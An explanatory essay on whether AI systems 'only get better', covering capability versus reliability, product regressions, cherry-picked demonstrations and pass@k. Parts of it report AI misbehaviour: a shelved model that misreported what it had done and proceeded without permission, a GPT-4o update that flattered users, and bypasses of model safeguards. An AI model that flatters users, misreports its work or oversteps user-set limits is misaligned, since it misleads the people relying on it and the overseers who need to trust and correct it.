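# Will AI "only get better"? Judging where AI capabilities are heading from early demonstrations

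## What people mean when they say AI will only get better

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, make pictures and carry out office work have improved a great deal since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but they still make mistakes, some of them strange. When someone complains about a mistake, others often answer that AI will only get better, or that today's system is the worst anyone will ever use. People rely on that answer when they decide whether to buy a system, learn to work with one, or ignore AI for another year. They mean several different things by it, and how good the answer is depends on which one they mean.

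Two American political bloggers had this argument in February 2024, just after OpenAI showed clips from Sora, a program that turns a written description into video. The clips were remarkable but had odd faults. Commenters in *Dream Theater*, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, spotted a cat with three front paws and an octopus with suckers on top of its tentacles. The blogger who writes as Atrios suspected that editing out a sixth finger would take more work than it was worth. He granted that "these things will always get better", but added that "some things need to be better than pretty good to be useful."

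Kevin Drum quoted him and replied on his own blog, Jabberwocking, in *AI video isn’t perfect yet. So what?* Drum pointed out that ChatGPT was only fifteen months old. He could understand doubts about driverless cars, which had seemed "almost there" for most of a decade. But he argued that the programs behind ChatGPT could improve at half their current rate and still be "on track to take over the world by the end of the decade."

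This doesn't quite answer Atrios, who had already conceded the improvement and was asking whether AI video would meet a certain standard. To answer him, Drum would have needed to say how good AI video must be to save an editor time, and why the programs will get that good. But Atrios also gives no reason to think that AI video will stop at pretty good.

### Capability, reliability and usefulness

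Drum was writing about large language models, which predict which word is likely to come next in a text. Repeating this many times produces a paragraph, an essay or computer code. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies innovation, described this on a McKinsey podcast as a new use of an old business technique. Firms had long used past data to predict how many widgets they would sell, and now software predicts the next word of a sentence.

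A model gets its skill from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit many examples. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. They then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An AI agent is a model set up to act as well as reply. Given a task, it takes an action, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web, then looks at the result and acts again. To work over many steps, it needs a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model.

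Atrios's complaint depends on the difference between what such a system can do and what it is good for. A capability is something a system can do under some conditions, perhaps once in ten tries with an expert operating it. Reliability is how often it succeeds across all the cases it meets in use. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in remarks included in Lenny Distilled's *Kevin Weil* that a company builds a very different product on a model that is right 60% of the time than on one that is right 95% or 99.5% of the time. Those models fail two times in five, one time in twenty and one time in two hundred, respectively. Failing two times in five is acceptable when a user can read and discard the bad drafts, but not when a program is paying invoices.

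Usefulness differs from capability because it depends on the person and the job, including how long the output takes to check, how much harm an error does, and what the alternatives are. It can increase even when capability doesn't. Mollick compared two tools that let a chatbot write and run small programs in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a summer 2024 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. OpenAI's tool had been available for over a year and could do more, but Anthropic's newer one was quicker and easier to use, which was enough for him to prefer it. His view of AI video in the same essay is closer to Atrios's than one might expect. He writes that producing realistic and interesting video is one threshold, and that producing a commercial tool that replaces professional filmmakers is quite another, since users have little control over the figures in the video and the process fits badly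 with the way film crews work.

### Where the slogan comes from

Mollick is also the source of a much-repeated wording of the slogan. His book *Co-Intelligence*, published in April 2024, offers four rules for working with AI, which he went through that June on a podcast from Stanford Seed (2024), a programme for entrepreneurs in emerging markets. The rules, all instructions to users, are to always invite AI to the table, be the human in the loop, treat AI like a person, and assume this is the worst AI you will ever use. Mollick applied the last rule to start-ups that were building elaborate scaffolds to get round the weaknesses of current models, and asked why that was a bet on the future. In the same conversation he said, "We don’t know how good AI is going to get." *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* reports that the book ends with four possible futures, the first of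 which is no further growth.

People who repeat the claim tend to drop its hedges. Big Think, presenting the same four rules to managers, explained the last one with the words "AI is only going to get better", though it went on to quote Mollick's own doubts. *Worst AI Principle*, a reader's notes by parmsam, goes further and turns the instruction to "assume" into a prediction, advising people to design their work on the assumption that a model's specific weaknesses will be gone in the next version.

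Executives at AI companies make the prediction outright. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Stanford audience in 2024 that GPT-4, then the company's best model, was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use". Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024) shows that he was answering a question about whether the cost of building such models worried him, and was defending both the spending and the habit of releasing imperfect products early. According to The Decoder, he added at the same event that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and GPT-6 a lot smarter again, and that "we are not near the top of this curve". A year later Weil said in Lenny's Podcast's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025) that today's model is "the worst AI model you will ever use for the rest of your life". He concluded that developers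 should design products for abilities that are just emerging rather than pile up scaffolding around present limits, an approach the episode notes call model maximalism. These executives are well informed, but they also sell the models, and a customer who believes them has a reason to buy before the product is good enough.

The slogan also appears in research. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper about training models to find errors in computer code, concludes that the intelligence of language models "will only continue to improve. Human intelligence will not." In the paper's results, however, models that caught more of the real bugs also tended to report more bugs that did not exist. One version of OpenAI's critic made fewer false reports than ordinary ChatGPT but could also be less thorough. Which is better depends on whether a missed bug or a false alarm does more harm.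 Mollick quoted the paper's line at the end of his essay, adding that it may not be true forever.

Mollick had a more practical suggestion, which he calls an impossibility list. A person or firm writes down the tasks that AI narrowly failed in their own trials, and tries them again whenever a new model appears. His sample entry was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery for the reader to solve. He also described the kind of success the list is meant to catch. Early in 2024, GPT-4 stumbled when he asked it to do jobs like copying figures out of an old document and charting them. Some months later, two newer models did the job almost without fault, and he decided to use AI for such work from then on, while still checking it.

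Such a list takes little effort to keep and replaces argument with testing. But it is biased because it includes only near misses. Crossing off one entry after another shows the keeper that later systems tend to succeed where earlier ones narrowly failed, but it teaches them little about failures that were never close.

### Four claims in one slogan

In its mildest sense, the slogan is advice to plan on the assumption that better tools are coming. This advice can be sound even when improvement is doubtful, because it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose a firm would spend $200 in staff time to retry a failed task on a new model, and would lose $4,000 by overlooking a model that could do the task. The retry is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in twenty. Rebuilding a department's work on the assumption that the next model will lack a particular weakness is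 a much bigger bet, and needs much better odds to be worthwhile. To decide, the firm needs a rough probability of improvement within the planning period and an estimate of how much it would lose by being wrong in each direction.

Expecting better tools can also be a reason to wait. In January 2024 One Useful Thing discussed the "Wait Calculation", an idea from interstellar travel. With today's rockets, a voyage to Barnard's Star would take about 12,000 years. A fusion-powered ship, if anyone builds one, might take less than fifty, so a crew leaving 11,950 years later would still arrive first. Waiting makes sense as long as each year of delay shortens the journey by more than a year. A company about to spend two years building software that next year's model may make unnecessary faces the same calculation. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the better technology arrives.

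A different claim is that the frontier, the best performance reached by any existing system at a given date, will not fall. This is true almost by definition, because once a system can do something, the best existing performance cannot drop below that level unless the system disappears and nobody can rebuild it. Supporting the claim only requires evidence that developers keep their models or the knowledge of how to make them. It is also a weak claim, since "the worst AI you will ever use", taken literally, would still be true if progress stopped completely and the best model stayed the same. The claim also does not cover the product a particular person uses, which a company can change for the worse.

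Most people who answer a complaint with the slogan mean something stronger, that the fault in question will go away. Evidence of general progress is weak support for this, because a model can improve on many tasks without improving on the one that matters. Better support would be a series of measurements of that fault over successive versions, together with some account of its cause. Mollick produced a small series of this kind by giving four versions of the image generator Midjourney, all released within about a year, the same request for a fashion photograph inspired by Van Gogh. The first result was laughable, the second was a passable illustration, the third looked like a retouched photograph, and the fourth was hard to tell from a real one. This is decent evidence about still pictures of that kind, but it comes from one request judged by one person, and it doesn't show how often the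 fourth version gets a hand wrong.

The most demanding claim adds a date or a standard, such as that the fault will be gone by next year or will be so rare that nobody needs to check. Supporting it requires a measured rate of progress, a stated level that counts as good enough, and a reason to believe that the rate will hold until that level is reached. One such measure is the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Drum's remark about taking over the world by 2030 has a date but no standard. One of his commenters objected that nobody knows what taking over the world means and asked for an actual prediction. The commenter gave an example that can be checked, which was that fewer than half of Google queries would pass through a language model by the end of the decade.

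### The argument from progress

Someone who answers a complaint about AI with the slogan is usually relying on an argument with four premises.

1. AI systems have improved quickly in recent years.
2. The causes of that improvement will continue to operate.
3. The fault in question is of a kind that those causes remove.
4. They will remove it soon enough, and thoroughly enough, to matter for the decision at hand.

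If all four premises hold, the present fault is a poor reason to dismiss AI for the purpose in question. But people tend to state only the first and leave the rest implied. A reader who is certain of premise 1 and thinks each of the others is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should be about 51% confident in the conclusion, much less than the slogan conveys.

Readers objected to every premise in the comments under Drum's post. One denied the first, at least for his own work, saying he kept asking the latest versions to write a short introduction or tidy an email and kept getting garbage. Others disputed the second. One said that every complex technology advances quickly while there are easy problems to solve and slows when only the hard ones are left. Another thought that the next steps would take at least ten times the computing power, and that developers had already used up the text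 of the internet. Drum's post had anticipated a slowdown. He wrote that earlier methods had topped out and language models probably would too, but that by then computing power would have grown another thousandfold and made a better successor possible. He may be right, but this premise is weaker than it looks because it rests on the expectation that someone will find a new method, which nobody can examine yet.

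Drum doesn't address premise 3, which is where his commenters did best. Two of them took up his contrast with driverless cars and argued that language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing writing, whereas a driving system needs data from real cars on real roads, which accumulates slowly however fast the computers are. On this view, some problems are limited by data rather than computation, and we can infer little about one kind from progress on the other. A third commenter suggested training the cars in simulation. The reply was that a simulation realistic enough to learn from might be as hard to build as the driving system. Neither side had figures, but they had at least begun to argue about what limits a particular system. Atrios's objection concerns premise 4.

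### The argument from failure

Sceptics have an argument of the same shape, and they too tend to state only its beginning.

1. Today's systems fail at the task.
2. The failure comes from the way these systems work, and that will continue.
3. The failure is of a kind that more data, more computing power and better engineering do not remove.
4. Nothing else, such as a new method or a scaffold that catches the errors, will remove it within the time that matters.

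One of Drum's commenters came close to saying all of this. He called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together based on which words have appeared together before, without understanding them. He doubted that anyone could really deal with their tendency to make things up as long as that was true. Another commenter said the models had a picture only of language, not of the real world, and were closer to a parlour trick than to anything useful.

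Both of them offer a cause, which is more than "it got this wrong, so it will always get it wrong". Their arguments are weakest where they infer from that cause that the failures are permanent. In a 2026 interview with Sana, Mollick said that rates of fabrication had dropped, though not to zero, and that models could now do several hours of work on their own. He described StrongDM, a small security company that has shipped software which no employee wrote or even read. Even allowing for Mollick's enthusiasm, this is hard to describe as a parlour trick. The commenter's doubt that fabrication could be cured has held up better, if a cure means getting to zero, but he was wrong if he meant that the problem would not shrink.

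The interview does not support treating progress as guaranteed. Mollick discussed the growth in the length of tasks that models can handle and said that "there's no particular reason to expect that this would keep going". He then said that the AI companies see no barrier ahead and "seem to be right so far". He also named a persistent weakness, long-form fiction, and offered several causes. The models write in clichés, cannot plan a plot well enough, and are trained to be too nice, so nothing bad happens to anyone in their stories. If the niceness comes from training, a developer who cared about novels could presumably train for something else. The plotting may be harder to fix, and crueller stories from a new model would not be evidence that its plotting had improved.

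## Whether AI systems ever get worse

The slogan is easiest to defend if it means that the frontier will not fall. The numbers inside a trained model, called weights, don't wear out with use, and their owner can copy them like any other file. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. If a company lost its best model, its staff would still know how they made it, and much of the method would be in published papers or known to former employees at competitors. When a company withdraws a model on purpose, its rivals have good reason to sell something equivalent.

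These protections aren't equally strong. A copy preserves everything the model could do. Rebuilding a large model takes months, and rivals replace only what customers will pay for, so an unusual ability in a model with secret weights could disappear when its owner deletes the file. Back-ups also don't keep a model's knowledge current. A model learns from text that ends at some date, so one that answered questions about current tax law well in 2024 will probably answer them worse each year, even though its weights are the same. Still, for frontier capabilities to decline broadly, several companies would have to lose or delete their best work at about the same time, and no publicly known setback since ChatGPT's release has come close to that.

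### What exists, what is on offer and what a user gets

People who say that AI can't get worse usually mean the best system in existence, while people who complain that it has got worse mean the program they are using. It also matters which systems the public is allowed to use, and that can change even when the best system and the program someone is using stay the same.

Access to two Claude models changed abruptly in June 2026. On June 9 their maker, Anthropic, released them as versions of a single underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, went on general release. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)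 explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a fragile truce.

The model still existed during those nineteen days, so the frontier had not moved. But customers who had started to rely on Fable 5 had to go back to an older model.

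The restored product also differed from the original. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The service passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers whose harmless requests are flagged get worse service than they did on June 10.

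The episode is some evidence that other models fill the gap when one disappears. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was arguing that the bypass was minor. The comparison also covers only things that weaker models could already do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the test did not measure how quickly a rival could have matched that ability.

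### Why "better" does not rank every pair

Companies seldom remove a model without replacing it. The replacement is usually better in some ways and worse in others, so it may be unclear whether users have gained. Suppose a company offers two models with these invented scores.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Cost per answer | 2 cents | 5 cents |
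| Time per answer | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Agrees when the user says something false | 8% of the time | 20% of the time |

We can safely call one model better than another if it is at least as good on every measure and ahead on at least one. By that rule, neither A nor B is better, because B is more accurate and faster, while A is cheaper and agrees with false statements less often. A new model that answered 95% of questions correctly, cost 2 cents, took 3 seconds and agreed with false statements 8% of the time would be better than both. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

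The choice between A and B depends on how much each measure matters to the user. If each wrong answer costs a dollar to fix, an answer from A costs 14 cents on average (2 for the answer and 12 for the errors), and one from B costs 11 cents. If a wrong answer costs only 10 cents to fix, A costs 3.2 cents and B costs 5.6. The two cost the same when an error costs 50 cents to fix. These figures leave out speed and flattery, and someone who wants a chatbot to find the holes in a business plan might prefer A whatever the errors cost. If the company now retires A, that person is worse off, but a chart of accuracy over time shows no decline because the best available accuracy is still 94%.

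OpenAI had to judge a real pair like this in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a job. But it was less reliable when explaining what it had done, carried on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

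Such a trade-off could arise because training a model to push through obstacles should help it finish more jobs, but some of those obstacles are limits that the user set on purpose. Jain's reported remarks give the direction of these changes but not their size, so outsiders can't tell how bad the trade-off was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour.

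In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it worse in one respect: it flattered users more. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause and how the company's tests missed the fault. During training, OpenAI scores a model's draft answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

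OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and user feedback instead. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. The update had been an improvement in user approval, the measure the company trusted most. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

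### Whether GPT-4 lost an ability in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model got worse. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When the models were asked whether numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Half the numbers were prime, so the June version did about as well as random guessing. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged four characters and almost always answered "no".

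The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this and tested the models on 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default answer had changed.

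This can't be the whole explanation, because the later version of the paper includes 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the March version still did much better. The two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites in their range divide by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could identify 16,450 as even. So it was probably applying the easy tests correctly and guessing when they were inconclusive, whereas the June version answered that almost every number was not prime.

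Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case for their general point that a model's behaviour can change without a change in its capabilities. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, a long and expensive stage that a company never repeats for the same model. Cheaper fine-tuning follows, often several times, and affects which abilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. The prime-number results fit this account. When the researchers left out the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap seen with the instruction therefore came from written working that the June version no longer produced when asked, though a different prompt might have brought it back.

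In the coding test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version passed on 70% of the problems and the March version on 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but a company whose software ran its answers directly would have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to such a company that the model still has the ability.

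Other scores moved in both directions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, which makes it less useful for simulating a survey but is perhaps an improvement for people who think a chatbot shouldn't give opinions. A well-known trick for getting round its safety training worked on 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Its accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some mistakes while making new ones. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

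### When the weights stay the same and the product gets worse

A chatbot depends on more than its model's weights. The company also runs the model on many servers, adds hidden instructions to each conversation, and may use other software to choose which of several models answers, and any of these can go wrong.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September of that year. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. A second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most likely next word.

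While the routing bug was active, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had serious problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders can't check that, but the bugs it describes would be enough to explain the complaints.

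OpenAI had a similar problem that August at the launch of GPT-5. The model came in four variants of different strength, with an optional mode for longer reasoning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* explains that a router assigned each prompt to a variant. Part of the router failed for much of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's admission that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Users with hard questions weren't reliably reaching the stronger variants, which were unchanged.

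Altman's post, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog, also promised that paying Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI would watch how many did so while deciding how long to offer its older models. Nobody would have needed this choice if GPT-5 had been better for everyone. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned to switch users who reached their message limit to smaller versions of GPT-5 until the limit reset, so a heavy user could have a weaker assistant in the afternoon than in the morning.

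Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, this time because of decisions about the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Users could turn it back up, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change in April after users complained. On March 26 it began clearing the model's old reasoning when someone returned to a session after an hour away, to save that person money. This was supposed to happen once, but a bug cleared the reasoning again at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 the company told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader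 set, and the company removed the instruction. None of the three changes affected developers who connected to the models directly rather than through Anthropic's products.

Companies sometimes replace a simple, working tool with a more capable one that does the old jobs badly. Google has been replacing Google Assistant, its older voice program, with its AI model Gemini. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*, a Czech news article, describes users who have trouble making calls, setting timers and controlling navigation by voice. In a poll by the technology site Android Authority, about 42% called Gemini a step back from Assistant and 13% called it a clear improvement. Respondents chose to take part, so annoyed users were probably overrepresented. The complaint is still plausible, because being able to summarise a long document doesn't help with setting a timer if the connection to the phone's clock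 is poor.

### How far to trust complaints

The same article reports another Android Authority poll, in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said that Gemini had got worse in recent months. Even this many complaints don't prove that Gemini declined, because people's standards may have changed instead.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether people become harder to please when the models stay the same. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The analysis includes only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, which left about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same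 pair. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model in a pair won about as often in 2024 as before, so people still agreed on which answer was better but were less willing to accept either.

A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because the same voters became harsher over time. Harder questions might explain some of it, and the data don't include the prompt text needed to check, but the rise also appears among easy English prompts. The votes stop in 2024, so they aren't evidence about whether Gemini declined in 2026. They do show that people would probably complain of decline even if a product stayed the same while its competitors improved.

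That is a reason to investigate complaints rather than dismiss them. In both of the Claude episodes the users were right, and the company's tests had missed the fault. A better check is to put a fixed set of questions to the system on different dates, and to repeat them on the same day to see how much the answers vary by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this for GPT-3.5's answers to opinion polls. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of the answers changed between the versions. Such changes have continued. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

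### Which version of the claim survives

The frontier claim holds in these cases if we apply it to one measure and one fixed task at a time, since none of them gives good evidence that the best performance in existence fell. The claim fails for public access, which a government or a company can end in a day, and for products, which have repeatedly got worse for weeks at a time. It is therefore little use as a reply to someone who complains that a chatbot did a job well last month and does it badly now.

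The guarantee also covers the product for people who download a model with published weights and run it on their own computers with software they control. Nobody else can alter or withdraw that system, so they need not accept anything worse later. Customers of a hosted service depend on the company to keep the old version running, and the dated versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered developers in 2023 came with only a few months' support.

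## What a selected demonstration can prove

A single success is enough to move the frontier. The public usually learns of such a success from a demonstration, and whoever gives it chooses what to show. OpenAI picked the Sora clips that Drum and Atrios argued about. Viewers could see what Sora did in those clips, but not how many worse ones OpenAI had left out.

### Possibility and frequency

A genuine success proves that a system can do a task under the conditions of that attempt. If a program has written a correct proof of a theorem, later failures don't change the fact that it can write one. A failure proves much less, because a system that succeeds nine times in ten may happen to fail when someone is watching. It may also fail because the user worded the request badly or a website was down. To show that a system can't do a task at all, a sceptic needs either an account of how it works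 that rules the task out, or failures under so many different conditions that nothing promising remains to try.

This asymmetry helps optimists, who need only one example to win an argument about what is possible. But one success doesn't show how often the system succeeds, and neither does one failure. The success could have come from a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts or from one that almost never fails.

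Repeated failures limit how high a system's success rate is likely to be. A system with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail sixty times in a row less than 5% of the time, so after sixty straight failures we can be fairly confident that its rate under those conditions is below 5%. That rules the system out for someone who needs an answer today, but perhaps not for someone who can make thousands of attempts and recognise a good one.

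The conditions of a demonstration matter as much as its outcome. They include the prompt, the tools, the money spent, what people set up beforehand and any help they gave along the way. Viewers who know nothing about these conditions may well assume the system was run the way they would use it themselves.

### How selection hides the success rate

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a company films n attempts and publishes the best one, this is the probability that the published attempt is a success.

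If a company films 50 attempts by a weak system that succeeds 5% of the time, the probability that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the company has about a 92% chance of getting a success it can publish. A strong system that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to produce one, and the two published films may look exactly alike.

If 1,000 companies with the weak system and 1,000 with the strong one each film 50 attempts, all the companies with the strong system will publish a success, and so will about 923 of the others. Of those 1,923 films, 52% come from strong systems. A viewer who started at even odds should therefore be only about 52% confident, after seeing such a film, that the system is strong.

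Now suppose that each company announces in advance that it will make one attempt and show the result whatever happens. About 900 of the strong systems succeed, and about 50 of the weak ones. A viewer who sees a success should be about 95% confident that the system is strong, and a viewer who sees a failure should be only about 10% confident. The film of a success could be identical with or without the advance announcement. The following table gives the results for other numbers of attempts.

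| Attempts filmed | Chance that the weak system yields a success | Chance that a published success comes from the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a company made. They also can't see which companies tried and published nothing, although if a company published nothing after 50 attempts, that would be very strong evidence that its system was weak.

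Assuming that attempts are independent is a simplification. If a system fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail the same way all 50 times, and filming more attempts won't help. On the other hand, people who make demonstrations learn from failed attempts. They reword the prompt or choose an easier example, which raises the chance of success for the example they film but not for anyone else's. They can also try 50 different tasks once each and show the one that worked. The audience then sees a real ability but not the 49 failures, which may have been on tasks that look just as easy.

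Editing makes selection more powerful. Suppose a task has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes all ten in a row only 11% of the time. If the company films each step up to three times and joins the good takes together, it gets a flawless film 92% of the time. So it matters whether a demonstration is one unbroken recording.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers often give an AI system several attempts at a task and measure its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula used for the company's films. The weak system above has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of 92%.

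Testers can estimate pass@k by counting how many of the possible groups of k attempts include a success. Say a system makes ten attempts at a problem and two succeed. The ten attempts form 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of those contain neither success. The other 196 contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 196/252, or about 78%.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over many tasks, so very different systems can get the same score. If one system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and another has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first system's pass@5 is still 50%, while the second's is 97%. More attempts help only with a system like the second.

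A high pass@k isn't misleading if the reader knows what k is. It is a sensible measure when something can easily identify a good attempt, such as a computer that checks a proof or runs tests on code. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a customer who gets one answer and can't check it. For a business that needs every attempt to work, it is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

### Two misleading films

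The calculation assumes that the published success is genuine. Two well-known films fell short of that, in different ways.

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving along side streets and a highway and into a parking lot, while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. According to a caption, he was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the car had driven itself with "no human input at all" (Fortune, 2023).

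Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, gave a different account in July 2022, testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) reports that the film showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one, neither of which the system could do. The car followed a route the team had chosen in advance, and human drivers had stepped in, according to Boing Boing (2023). A Tesla owner noted in the forum thread *Tesla promoting self-driving video was staged* that the car also hit a fence while parking itself. Elluswamy said the film was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get at the time.

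Even if we knew the number of takes, this film would show at most that a car could cover one prepared route with a driver ready to take over. That contradicts the claim of no human input, and it is not evidence of how the car would perform on a street the team hadn't prepared for.

In Google's December 2023 film introducing Gemini, a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and plays rock, paper, scissors while a voice comments on each action straight away, as if Gemini were watching and listening. Google later confirmed that its staff had shown the model still images from the footage and typed their questions. They had also given it more help than viewers saw, such as a hint that the hand signs were part of a game. The film's description disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Google defended the film by saying that the prompts and answers were real and that it illustrated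 what people might build with Gemini.

The Gemini film is less misleading than Tesla's because the model did produce the answers. A viewer who learns how the film was made can still conclude that Gemini could interpret selected photographs when someone asked the right question. But the film gave the impression that Gemini could follow live events without anyone picking out the important moments, and typed questions about photographs don't test that.

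Both companies ended up defending their films as pictures of what was possible to build. That is a forecast, and a viewer should judge it as one. A misleading film leaves the viewer with no more evidence than before. Like an honest failure, it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and driverless taxis did eventually carry paying passengers.

### When the demonstration is a week of work

By 2026, many of the most striking demonstrations were blog posts rather than short films. Companies gave AI agents a large job, let them work for days, and described the result. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call such experiments open-world evaluations when somebody documents what the agent did. The evaluator gives an agent a long, realistic task once or a few times, allows people to help with incidental obstacles, and then studies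 the step-by-step logs of the agent's work instead of computing an average score. The group includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who disputed the finding that GPT-4 had got worse at recognising primes.

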